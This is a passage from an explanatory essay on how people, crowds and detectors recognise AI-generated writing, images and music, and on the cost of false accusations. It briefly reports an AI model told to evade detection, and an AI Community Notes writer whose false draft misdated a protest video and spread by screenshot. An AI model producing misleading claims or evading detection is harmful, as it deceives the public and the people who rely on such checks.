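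Five readers who often used language models for writing or editing judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one, which OpenAI's o1-pro had written. The majority never mistook a human-written article for an AI-generated one, and paraphrasing the AI articles didn't fool them. In the last round, the researchers gave o1-pro a guide to the clues these readers used and told it to avoid detection, but the majority still judged all 60 articles correctly.

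Individually, the five readers averaged about 91% accuracy. The formula predicts about 99% for a vote of independent judges this good, and the readers' vote reached 99.7%. They evidently made different mistakes, probably because they looked for different things. One noticed names (an Emily or a Sarah appeared in more than 60% of the articles by two of the models), while another considered whether the quotations sounded natural. A third came to treat slang and contractions as signs of a human writer and missed all 30 AI articles in the last round, but the others outvoted that reader.

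In the first round, four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. They did little better than guessing, yet rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average. They shared the misconception that people write more grammatically than models, when the opposite is true, and they tended to take any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. Adding more readers like these would not help much, because even if their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of five judges with 52% accuracy would be right only 54% of the time.

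The experiment doesn't show how many frequent users could match the five experts. Russell and colleagues found one outstanding reader among their first five, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. The articles were all professional journalism in English, the models dated from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current ones. Each reader earned $2 per article, so a verdict from five cost $10. A university could pay that to check a disputed essay, but a platform could not afford it for every upload.

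Larger studies of ordinary readers had results much like those of the inexperienced group. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people judged pieces of news text, and their scores for human and machine writing were almost identical. They improved over the first 15 to 20 items, but after about 30 they tired and increasingly called everything fake. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews earlier research, including six experiments in which 4,600 people judged personal profiles with 50–52% accuracy. For poetry, readers' accuracy was 46.6%. If 101 independent readers each had that accuracy, their majority would be right about a quarter of the time.

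Expertise in a subject does not make up for unfamiliarity with how chatbots write. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of studies on how well people recognise AI-generated content, describes a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human-written ones.

### Pictures and songs

Estimates of how well people recognise AI images vary widely. In Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, 1,667 adults correctly judged 85% of portraits that were either real photographs or versions made by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. Accuracy fell from 88.5% for people in their twenties to 65.9% for those in their sixties. In a much larger online game, more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements and were right 62% of the time. In Pavão (2025), *We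 are not able to identify AI-generated images*, 165 people averaged 54% accuracy on pictures chosen to be difficult.

The choice of pictures probably explains much of the difference, and it also determines whether voting would help. Pavão found that some images were consistently more deceptive than others, which is another kind of shared mistake. Suppose people are right 75% of the time about half the images and 33% of the time about the other half, for an average of 54%. A large crowd's majority vote would then be right about nearly every image in the first half and wrong about nearly all the rest, so its accuracy would be about 50%, slightly worse than the average person's.

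Listeners seem to need a close comparison to recognise AI-generated music. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), they heard one human song and one AI song. They did no better than guessing when the researchers paired the songs at random, but they could tell them apart when the two were very similar. Someone who hears an unfamiliar song on a streaming service has no closely matched song to compare it with, and the listeners who exposed The Velvet Sundown could also use the band's lack of a history as evidence.

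### What discussion adds

On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, people discuss whether pictures and videos are real. Some users submit items whose origin they already know and send the answer privately to a bot. After 12 hours, the bot publishes the answer and a score summarising what the commenters believed. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, analysed 285 such posts from the forum's first year with the bot:

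| Community's judgement | AI-generated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 95 | 55 |
| Real | 24 | 111 |

The community was right 72% of the time. It caught 80% of the AI items but wrongly flagged a third of the real ones. Among the 44 videos, it caught 18 of the 21 AI items and wrongly flagged 8 of the 23 real ones. The video sample is small, but good evidence on how crowds judge current AI video is scarce.

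Individual commenters who gave a reason were right 66% of the time. A majority of 15 independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 90% of the time. Threads on the forum averaged about 36 comments, though not every comment gave a verdict. The community still did no better than 72%, probably partly because commenters made the same mistakes. Elmas also looked at 20 posts on which exactly three people had given a reasoned verdict. The majority was wrong on 11, and nine of those were real items that it called AI.

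Members became more suspicious during the year. The odds that they would flag a real item as AI-generated rose by about 16% a month. They also seemed to catch more of the AI items, so their overall accuracy did not change significantly. A crowd that has learned to expect AI content can therefore catch more of it without getting better at distinguishing it from real content.

Discussion helps most when someone finds the source. Only 3.9% of the comments that gave reasons mentioned outside evidence such as a reverse image search, but 20.6% of the bot's summaries of discussions did. A link to the original photograph, published years earlier, can settle a question that dozens of opinions about hands and shadows leave open, and everyone can check it. A wrong source can also convince a whole thread. The forum's rules discourage members from posting answers to these puzzles, so people might search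 for sources more often elsewhere.

The test has other limits. Users picked items they thought would be hard to judge, about 63% never sent in the answer, and commenters could read earlier comments before deciding.

### AI pictures and videos on X

Community Notes is a much larger crowd with a stricter way of counting votes. As R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains, an algorithm infers each rater's ideological position from past ratings. In its basic form, it models the rating that person u gives note n as

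rating ≈ μ + a_u + b_n + v_u v_n

Here μ is the average rating, a_u is how generous the rater is, and v_u and v_n are the positions of the rater and the note. The remaining term, b_n, is how helpful people find the note whatever their politics. X shows the note if b_n is high enough. If only one side likes a note, the product v_u v_n accounts for its good ratings and b_n stays low.

This method can cancel out mistakes that only one political side makes. But mistakes about AI images need not be political. If people on both sides believe that very smooth skin proves a portrait is synthetic, they can all approve a note that wrongly labels a retouched photograph as AI-generated.

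Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, used the notes to build CONVEX, a dataset of misleading pictures and videos. They began with 1.8 million notes, written between January 2021 and January 2026, that called a post misleading. A keyword search found those about images or video. After dropping posts that were no longer available, they had about 66,000 pairs of a note and an image post and 86,000 pairs of a note and a video post. They then divided the pairs into real media with a misleading description, edited media, and AI-generated media:

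1. Words in the note, such as "photoshopped" or "AI-generated", determined one label.
2. Gemma 3, a model from Google, chose another after receiving the post, the picture or video, and the note.
3. If the two labels differed, Gemma chose again with the keyword label as extra information, and the majority of the three labels decided.

The researchers checked 600 pairs by hand and agreed with 91% of the AI labels for images and 87% of those for videos. About 16% of the image pairs and 13% of the video pairs had the AI label. The next table gives the median time until someone wrote a first note, and the share of posts on which at least one note reached consensus:

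| | First note on images | First note on videos | Consensus on images | Consensus on videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading description | 9.4 hours | 9.1 hours | 28.4% | 29.5% |
| Edited | 8.5 hours | 9.8 hours | 30.4% | 29.9% |
| AI-generated | 11.7 hours | 11.3 hours | 30.5% | 36.2% |

Volunteers took longer to question AI content, even though AI images were 1.56 times as common among the most popular 1% of image posts as in the whole collection. Users tended to like AI posts rather than reply to or share them, which may be one reason for the delay.

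Once a note existed, raters agreed on it more often for AI videos than for other videos. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that agreement is easier because of visible flaws and links to AI tools that seem to confirm the suspicion. This includes agreement that a note is not helpful, in which case X does not show it. The researchers report that 81.4% of the notes on AI videos were Helpful, presumably counting only notes with a verdict, since most of the posts never had a verdict.

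CONVEX contains only posts that at least one person wrote a note about, so it leaves out any AI video that fooled everyone. The share of all AI videos that volunteers catch is therefore almost certainly lower than 36.2%.

A first note written at 11.3 hours may also not become visible to readers until later. *The trust-consensus paradox* (De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) found a median delay of 15.6 hours between a post and its visible note, for English-language posts on all subjects. Results were worse during emergencies. Of the 50 popular posts it collected with false or harmful claims about two hurricanes in 2024, only 10% ever had a visible note, after a median of 46 hours. Most people see a post in its first few hours, so the correction comes too late for them.

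Volunteers often mention AI in their notes but seldom name a particular system. In CONVEX, 60.6% of the notes on AI images referred to AI, and 9.5% named a system. For AI videos, the figures were 53.0% and 12.3%. Volunteers named Grok, the chatbot built into X, most often, followed by ChatGPT for images and the video generator Sora for videos. Some of these notes named the suspected generator, but many linked to a chatbot's answer as evidence that the content was synthetic. The researchers did not count these links separately, but the links can appear in at most about one in ten notes on AI images and one in eight on AI videos, unless volunteers also cited systems that the researchers did not look for.

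### Six detectors and the crowd's own labels

Because volunteers had started to cite AI tools, Chrysidis and colleagues tested how reliable such tools are on images from X. They used all 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 with the AI label, and an equal number of real images that people had posted with misleading descriptions. Three of the detectors were specialised tools and three were general-purpose models that can interpret images:

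| Detector | Type | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | Specialised | 41.5% | 24.7% | 58.3% |
| RINE | Specialised | 52.8% | 30.5% | 61.0% |
| B-Free | Specialised | 52.7% | 27.8% | 62.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | General | 70.2% | 31.0% | 69.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | General | 52.3% | 21.2% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | General | 55.0% | 15.1% | 69.9% |

The best two detectors were right only about 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The detectors also did worse on newer images. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the true positive rate (the share of AI images correctly flagged) fell from 74.7% to 39.3% for RINE, from 70.7% to 41.7% for B-Free, from 82.2% to 62.2% for Gemma and from 61.1% to 45.7% for Grok. The false positive rates hardly changed.

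These rates depend on the crowd being right, because an image counts as AI-generated here if a volunteer's note treated it that way. The hand check could catch a misread note, but the researchers had no confession or generator log to show whether the volunteer was right. People disagree about which posts contain AI content even when they can read the notes. In Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, three trained assistants each reviewed 400 posts with their notes. Their agreement scored 0.32 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

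Gemma may have had an advantage because models from the same family helped assign the labels. It had access to the notes when labelling and only to the images in the test, but any bias in how it classifies images could have affected both the labels and its test results.

Wrong labels could make detectors appear to get worse. If volunteers called more real photographs AI in 2025, as members of r/RealOrAI did, a detector that correctly passed those photographs would seem to miss more AI images. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the whole decline, though. If every AI label was right in early 2023 and RINE's true error rates never changed, about 80% of the images labelled AI in late 2025 would have to be real photographs to produce RINE's apparent decline. The same calculation gives about 39% for Gemma and Grok, which is less implausible but still far more than the hand check suggests. Better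 image generators are probably the main cause.

### Who writes the notes

According to Indicator, between 30,000 and 40,000 people wrote at least one note in a typical month of 2024, but the most active 1% of authors wrote almost a third of all helpful notes that year, and the top 7.5% wrote half. If a few prolific authors share a mistaken idea of what AI images look like, their mistake can affect a large share of the notes. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) reports doubts, raised in interviews with 29 fact-checkers, about whether a system can stay reliable when it relies on a small group of unpaid volunteers, many of whom drop out.

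Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems write notes. R Street counted 24 active AI accounts between then and March 2026. They wrote 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of those rated Helpful. Indicator reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

One system now writes more than half of them by itself. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the Community Writer, which SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok, built on its Grok models. In June 2026 it produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed. It works in stages:

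1. One model estimates which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note, using their content, their popularity and requests from users.
2. Two versions of Grok research the post and draft notes, or decline to write one.
3. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike, or whose sources do not match the picture or video.
4. After submission, another model follows the ratings and deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings.

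People still decide which notes X shows by rating them. AI writers have added corrections that might not otherwise exist. By September 2026, the daily number of helpful notes was 86% higher than before AI writers arrived, and in June, 42% of posts with a helpful note had notes only from AI writers. When both the Community Writer and someone else proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. The delays in CONVEX mostly predate this system and may now be shorter.

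R Street found that AI writers marked 39.4% of their notes as being about manipulated media, which includes both edited and synthetic content, compared with 13.3% for human writers. Raters judged 18.0% of AI-written notes helpful and 8.9% of human ones. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested one AI writer on X and found the reverse, with 13.1% of its notes judged helpful and 18.0% of human ones. The AI writer submitted its notes later, so they received fewer ratings, which lowers the chance of being judged helpful.

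A Helpful rating does not prove that a note is true. SpaceXAI trained one of its two versions of Grok on what raters had found helpful. If raters share a misconception about AI images, this training could teach the model to write notes that confirm it, and the same raters would then approve them.

Even a note that raters never approve can mislead people. In October 2025, an AI writer drafted a note claiming that a news clip of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The video was current, and X never showed the note to the public. But CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that screenshots of the draft spread, and that Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on them.

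### When volunteers ask the same chatbot

Volunteers who consult the same AI tool are no longer independent judges. Suppose five people, judging independently, are each right 80% of the time. Their majority vote is then right 94% of the time. If each of them instead copies the same chatbot half the time, and the chatbot is also right 80% of the time, each person's accuracy stays at 80%, but the majority's falls to 86%, because one wrong answer from the chatbot can mislead several people at once. If they always copy it, the vote is no more accurate than the chatbot alone.

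Chatbots can also have much stronger biases than people do. Kim and colleagues gave 19 AI models the same kind of test they had given 1,667 adults. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.8%, above the average for people in their twenties. People were about equally accurate on real and AI-generated images, but Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 68% of the real photographs as AI-generated, and Llama 4 Maverick failed to recognise 91% of the images from ChatGPT. Claude Fable 5 caught every AI image but also flagged 23% of the real ones. Five volunteers who all relied on Claude Opus 4.8 could therefore all vote that a real portrait was fake, and anyone who saw only their votes would take this for strong evidence.

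Asking several different chatbots is a better check, but they can make the same mistakes. When Desai and colleagues asked models to name the laboratory behind a text, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon all attributed most texts from xAI and MiniMax to OpenAI. A volunteer who asked all three about one of these texts would often have received the same wrong answer.

The problem is particularly awkward on X, where a volunteer may ask Grok whether a picture is real and then use its answer to rate a note that another version of Grok wrote. Grok can also generate images, so the picture may have come from the same developer. The public data identify AI writers' accounts but do not record whether a human rater asked a chatbot before voting, so nobody can tell from the votes alone how many independent judgements a note has received.

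## How often will innocent work be blamed

The share of a detector's flags that are wrong depends on both its error rates and the base rate, which is the proportion of the checked work that is AI-generated. This share matters to anyone accused when an editor, a teacher or a volunteer acts on a flag.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a collection has N items. Let π be the base rate, s the detector's true positive rate and f its false positive rate. The collection contains Nπ AI-generated items, and the detector flags Nπs of them. It also contains N(1 − π) human-made items, and the detector wrongly flags N(1 − π)f of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

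precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

A weak detector might catch 55% of AI-generated items and wrongly flag 15% of human ones. GPT-5-mini had almost exactly these rates on the images from X that Chrysidis and colleagues tested. If a platform used such a detector to check a million items, 10% of them AI-generated, it would flag 55,000 items correctly and 135,000 wrongly, so its precision would be only 29%.

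On a test set that is half AI-generated, the same detector has a precision of 79%. Its error rates are the same as before, but there is now one human item for every AI item instead of nine. Good precision on a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision on a collection of mostly human work.

A strong detector that catches 90% of AI items and wrongly flags 0.1% of human ones would correctly flag 90,000 of the million items and wrongly flag 900, for a precision of 99%.

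Odds make the two detectors easier to compare:

odds that a flagged item is AI-generated = π/(1 − π) × s/f

The ratio s/f is how many times more likely the detector is to flag an AI item than a human one. It is about 3.7 for the weak detector and 900 for the strong one.

| Base rate | Precision of weak detector | Precision of strong detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 29% | 99% |
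| 1% | 4% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 47% |

Even the strong detector is wrong in more than half of its flags when only one item in 1,000 is AI-generated.

The risk to one person also grows with the number of their texts that a detector checks. If errors are independent and the false-positive rate is f, the probability of at least one wrong flag in n human-written texts is 1 − (1 − f)^n. Northern Illinois University (NIU) describes a Bloomberg test in which two detectors wrongly flagged 1–2% of 500 essays written before generative AI. At those rates, a student who wrote ten essays a year would have a 10–18% chance of at least one wrong flag. NIU puts the number of new college students in the United States at 2.235 million. If each of them wrote ten essays without AI, even the 1% rate would produce more than 220,000 wrong flags.

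### What independent tests have measured

The best commercial text detectors now make far fewer mistakes than that. Researchers usually measure this on writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which is almost certainly human. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays. The table sets their results beside those of other recent tests:

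| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 495 blog, fiction and scientific passages | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 academic abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 texts from before 2022 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–22 | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | not tested |

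A detector with a measured error rate of 0% on n independent texts could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 495 passages that is 0.6%, and slightly more here because several passages came from each author. The admissions essays are a particularly useful test because they were private. A detector's developer may have trained it on old blog posts and abstracts, labelled as human, but is unlikely to have seen these essays.

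Companies report lower false positive rates for their own detectors. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a rate of 0.004% for academic essays and quotes 0.51% from its competitor Turnitin. By its calculation, a university that receives 100,000 papers a year would see four false flags with Pangram and about 500 with Turnitin. A few hundred texts are too few to confirm a rate as low as 0.004%, which would take about 75,000 human-written texts with no false flags.

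The larger independent tests give mixed support for Pangram's figure of 0.004%. Its detector flagged two of the 20,100 web pages in the earlier test, where that rate predicts about one, so chance could explain the difference. But it flagged at least one essay from 0.3% of those who applied before ChatGPT, which is roughly 0.06% per essay, or about 15 times Pangram's figure. The rate is still very low, but a university would do better to measure it on its own students' old work than to rely on the company's figure.

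Other products are much worse. For *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?*, the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, ran ten of its own articles, all from 2022 or earlier, through five tools in May 2026. Pangram classed none of the text as AI and Originality.ai at most 1%. ZeroGPT gave scores between 5% and 76%, including 66% for an obituary of Joan Didion, and Sidekicker.ai gave every article at least 71%. Jabarian and Imas found that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text. Someone who checks a suspicious article with the first free tool they find could therefore get a result with no value as evidence.

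Detectors for pictures and music are also less reliable than the best text detectors. The six image detectors that Chrysidis and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 15–31% of real images, and three detectors in *MUSEBENCH* wrongly flagged between 5.6% and 72% of unfamiliar human music. The detector with the 5.6% rate was a retrained copy of Deezer's, for which Deezer's researchers had measured 0.03% on their own test data. About half of new uploads to Deezer are AI-generated. If a detector caught 97% of those and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human songs, about 95% of its flags would still be correct.

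### Whose work detectors flag too often

In 2023, detectors were especially likely to wrongly flag people writing in a second language. Liang and colleagues found that detectors misclassified 61% of essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated, but almost none by native writers. Fortune (2023) quoted their warning against using such tools in education. Newer detectors seem to have largely corrected this. Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test, although applicants to a competitive American programme probably write better English than most learners.

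Second-language writers can still draw more suspicion if they ask a chatbot to correct their English, since detectors often flag human writing that AI has polished. Other groups may face more suspicion for reasons unrelated to their prose. In a 2024 report by Common Sense Media, Black teenagers were twice as likely as white or Latino teenagers to say that their school had flagged their own writing as AI. Such reports don't show whether a detector or a teacher made the mistake.

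Accuracy also depends on the kind of text. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 errors in Epoch AI's test were on fiction, where it flagged one in ten human passages. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that all three leading commercial detectors were less accurate on passages under 50 words. Detectors that measure how predictable a text is can also mistake well-known human writing for AI output. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist interviewed in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), explains that text from a language model's training data, which can include published human work, is unusually predictable to that model.

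Text that the writer did not produce can affect the verdict. Isley and colleagues had to remove essay prompts, page headers and formatting marks that file conversion had left in the text. Removing them changed the verdict on 1,015 essays, 865 of which had previously been classified as AI.

The evidence on academic subjects is harder to interpret. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 27% of theology abstracts from 2023–25 but only 2% of chemistry abstracts. Abstracts with long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher, so the detector may be more prone to flag some kinds of scholarly prose. But it flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–15, which presumably had similar vocabulary. Theologians may have used AI more than chemists, or human academic prose may have come to resemble a chatbot's. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations without a record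 of how the recent abstracts were written. This problem will grow as tests on old writing become less representative of what people write now.

### What happens to the accused

Few accusations are later proved false, because a writer can seldom prove that no machine was involved. One clear error came in late 2022, when the science blogger Janelle Shane tested excerpts from her 2019 book and a detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written one of them. Nobody had accused her, and the book's date would have been a strong defence, but most people have no such defence for recent work.

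Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it as AI-generated. McGraw said she had written it herself, but did not argue further because the job was small. The client hired someone else and never withdrew the claim, though the client told NPR that the decision was based on experience and fit. McGraw believes she lost the work because of the flags. She now avoids em dashes and certain words, and sometimes leaves out commas to make her writing look more human.

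In May 2026, readers reported that Pangram had classed Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove", a winning story in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, as 100% AI-generated. The Authors Guild reported that the magazine *Granta* and the Commonwealth Foundation stood by the story and pointed out that detectors are imperfect, and that the foundation said it was reviewing how it selects winners. Their support did not establish whether a person or an AI had written the story.

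The dispute with the most money at stake rested on little more than suspicion. Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in chemistry, had a reported offer of more than $2 million from Macmillan's Minotaur imprint for two crime novels. People who had read the manuscript began to say it looked like AI, according to Illingworth's *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (2026). His agents withdrew it in July 2026. One of them said the agency had asked Falade about AI during the submission and could no longer substantiate his answers, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026). Falade denied using AI and said he had time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages. He also complained that no one had asked him anything once the rumours began. There was no formal finding, so the accusation remains neither proved nor disproved.

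Some people are penalised for suspected AI use without ever being accused. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied did not screen essays with detectors, but its admissions staff gave lower marks to essays they suspected of being AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the essay and whether GPTZero had flagged it. In a test set that was half AI-written according to GPTZero, about a third of the essays that staff thought were more likely AI were human. An honest applicant whose style resembles AI writing could therefore lose marks without a chance to respond.

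### Blaming the wrong developer

An examiner may be right that AI made an item and still blame the wrong company. Base rates matter here too, because an attribution to a developer that produces few images is more likely to be wrong. Suppose 40,000 of 100,000 AI-generated images came from a large developer and 1,000 from a small one. A classifier recognises 95% of the small developer's images but also attributes 2% of the large developer's images to the small one. It therefore attributes 950 images to the small developer correctly and 800 wrongly, so its precision for that developer is only 54%. Using these attributions to count harmful images per company would make the small developer look almost twice as active as it was.

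In general, if π_k is the share of items from source k and c_kj is the share of those that the classifier attributes to developer j, then

precision for developer j = π_j c_jj / Σ_k π_k c_kj

The calculation has to include human-made items as a source. Of the 190,000 items that the weak detector flagged, 135,000 were human-made. A closed-set classifier would attribute each of these to a developer, so 71% of its attributions would be wrong even if it never confused two models. An outsider should therefore determine whether AI made an item before trying to identify the developer.

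Sources other than AI companies can also be wrongly blamed. Klier and Baier showed that a standard camera test can wrongly match an AI-generated image to a phone. People can also forge some models' traces. A developer that runs its own model can at least search its records for the disputed item, though outsiders have to trust the search. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records, so, like a writer who kept no drafts, it would struggle to disprove the accusation.

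### Stricter thresholds and undecided verdicts

The most direct remedy is to require a higher score before flagging anything. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution choose a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will accept, then set each detector's threshold to meet it. With a cap of 0.5%, a detector should wrongly flag at most five of every 1,000 honest writers, however many others use AI. The Decoder reports that every detector in Jabarian and Imas's test except Pangram became much less accurate under such a cap.

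A cap on the false positive rate does not guarantee good precision, though. If 1% of texts are AI-generated and a detector catches 90% of them, a false positive rate of 0.5% means that more than a third of its flags are wrong. To reach a precision of P, the detector needs

f ≤ s × π/(1 − π) × (1 − P)/P

If 99% of the texts a detector flags must be AI-generated, and it catches 90% of AI-generated texts, it can wrongly flag at most about 0.1% of human-written texts when one text in ten is AI-generated. When one in 100 is, the limit falls to about 0.009%. An institution that expects little AI use therefore needs a stricter threshold than one that expects a lot.

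Raising the threshold also does little when a detector gives high scores to the work it wrongly flags. When Karr and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of recent abstracts flagged fell only from 15.8% to 14.9% for Pangram and from 10.1% to 8.6% for GPTZero. Most of the flagged abstracts scored well above either threshold, so if some of the flags were wrong, a modest change would not have removed them.

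Detection services could also give an "undecided" verdict for scores in the middle. ProudlyHuman, a company that certifies human work, combines several detectors and refuses a certificate if the result is above a set level. A person reviews less clear cases, and applicants can appeal. Its founder told the Reuters Institute that when work fails, the company says it "could not confirm" human authorship. Originality.ai avoids some weak verdicts by often refusing to process very short texts.

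An undecided verdict helps with borderline scores, but it would not have helped Shane, whose text scored 98.7%. A "mixed" verdict means that the detector attributes part of the text to AI, not that it is undecided. Mixed verdicts are wrong more often than plain AI verdicts. When Isley and colleagues counted mixed verdicts as flags too, the share of pre-ChatGPT applicants whom Pangram wrongly flagged rose from 0.3% to between 6% and 12%, depending on the year.

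How people treat an undecided case matters as much as the label. Falade lost the deal after his agents said they could not substantiate his account, even though they did not say that a machine had written his book. If "could not confirm" leads to the same penalty as "AI-generated", an undecided verdict does not protect innocent writers.

### Second evidence

Independent evidence can improve precision quickly, because each new piece multiplies the odds that an item is AI-generated. If the weak detector and a second one with the same error rates both flag an item, precision rises from 29% to 60%, provided their errors are independent. A third independent flag from such a detector would raise it to 85%.

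Two detectors may well make the same mistakes, however, because they respond to similar habits of style. They also disagree often enough to matter. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with Pangram on 1,000 news articles. Of the 500 that Pangram had flagged, GPTZero judged 108 to be human-written. It flagged 10 of the 500 that Pangram had cleared. Requiring both detectors to agree would have removed about a fifth of Pangram's flags in this sample. The comparison cannot show how many of those flags were mistakes, because nobody knew whether a person or AI had written the articles. McGraw's client had used several detectors, and their agreement did not settle that dispute.

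Evidence about the writer and how the text was written is more useful than another detector score. Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator suggests that an editor compare a reporter's new articles with old ones, talk to the reporter about the work and perhaps ask for the document's history. Karr and colleagues also recommend looking at drafts and hearing the author explain the work. Someone who understands every choice in a text and has a long record of revisions has a good defence. But a person can slowly retype a chatbot's text to create such a record, and an honest writer may have kept no drafts. A missing record should therefore count against a writer much less than a convincing one counts in their favour, or people will be punished simply for not saving their drafts.

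### Explanations and appeals

An explanation is useful to the accused if it identifies something they can check. The music detector that relies on spectral peaks can provide this, but text detectors offer much less. Callison-Burch lists some features that can contribute to a flag, such as "delve", frequent em dashes and lists of three. A writer can confirm that these features are in the text, but this does not show who put them there, because they are also common human habits. A list of suspicious features also leads honest people to write differently, as McGraw did when she changed her punctuation, and cheats can use the same list to avoid detection.

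The accused also needs to know which tool and version produced the result, and what its percentage means. The Authors Guild asks publishers to disclose their methods, stay informed about how accurate their tools are, and give authors a full chance to respond. It argues that cancelling a contract based only on a detector's result would breach it.

Appeals correct mistakes only if the reviewer considers something new, because running the same text through the same detector will usually give the same answer. A platform also has to reduce its detector's error rate before it can offer real hearings. If each review took ten minutes, appeals against the weak detector's 135,000 wrong flags would take 22,500 hours, compared with 150 hours for the strong detector's 900.

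Many people will not appeal. McGraw let the matter drop, and applicants who never learn that they are suspected cannot challenge the suspicion. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that a suspicious submission should end in "rejection, not an accusation". This policy is humane because it spares writers public shame, but it also leaves them unable to contest a mistake. That matters less at a magazine, which rejects most submissions anyway. The case for telling applicants is much stronger at a university, where a silent rejection can change someone's career.

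### Why a total is safer than a verdict

Mantzarlis considers Pangram "a pretty solid tool" at scale but is "extremely worried" about its use in individual cases. This distinction makes sense because an editor can estimate how much of a newsroom's output is AI-generated without knowing which flags are wrong, as long as they know how many are likely to be wrong.

The share of items that a detector flags, q, consists of correct and wrong flags:

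q = πs + (1 − π)f

Solving this for π gives the prevalence, which is another name for the base rate. Sensitivity is the true positive rate, and specificity is one minus the false positive rate:

prevalence = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The weak detector flagged 190,000 of a million items, or 19%. Its sensitivity is 0.55 and its specificity 0.85, so the estimated share of AI-generated items is (0.19 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.55 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.40, or 10%, which is correct. A detector can therefore measure the total even when 71% of its individual flags are wrong. This requires a large sample, because dividing by 0.40 magnifies random variation. With 1,000 randomly chosen items, the estimate would be 10% give or take 6 points, and with 10,000 it would be within about 2 points.

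The correction can also explain why two detectors disagree. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the recent abstracts that Karr and colleagues tested, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. But Pangram also caught more of the researchers' own AI rewrites from that period, 86.5% compared with GPTZero's 61.6%. If neither detector flags human abstracts, as the results from 2013–15 suggest, the corrected estimates of AI use are 17% for Pangram and 14% for GPTZero. With a sample of only 336 abstracts, chance could account for the remaining difference.

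These estimates depend on knowing the detector's error rates. If the weak detector actually flags 18% of human items instead of the assumed 15%, the estimate rises from 10% to almost 17%. If it flags only 10%, the estimate is −1%, which is impossible, so the examiner can at least tell that something is wrong. A similar mistake matters less with a strong detector. If its false positive rate were 0.5% instead of 0.1%, the estimate would rise only to 10.4%.

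An unknown sensitivity also makes it hard to estimate how many texts are AI-written. GPTZero flagged 29% of the admissions essays from 2025. Isley and colleagues could measure its false positive rate on earlier essays for the same programme, but not how many AI essays it missed. If it missed none, about 29% of the essays were AI-written, but if it caught only 62% of them, as it did with the rewritten abstracts, the figure would be 48%.

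Error rates also change over time, and this may not be visible in the estimate. Suppose the true share of AI items doubles from 10% to 20% while better generators reduce the weak detector's sensitivity from 55% to 35%. The detector still flags 19% of all items, so an examiner using the old rates would again report 10%. Image detectors on X have lost roughly this much sensitivity, so the share of AI items could grow rapidly while the estimate stays the same. To avoid this, examiners have to keep measuring both rates on recent items of known origin, but recent writing that is certainly human is increasingly hard to find.

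## What does music recognition teach?

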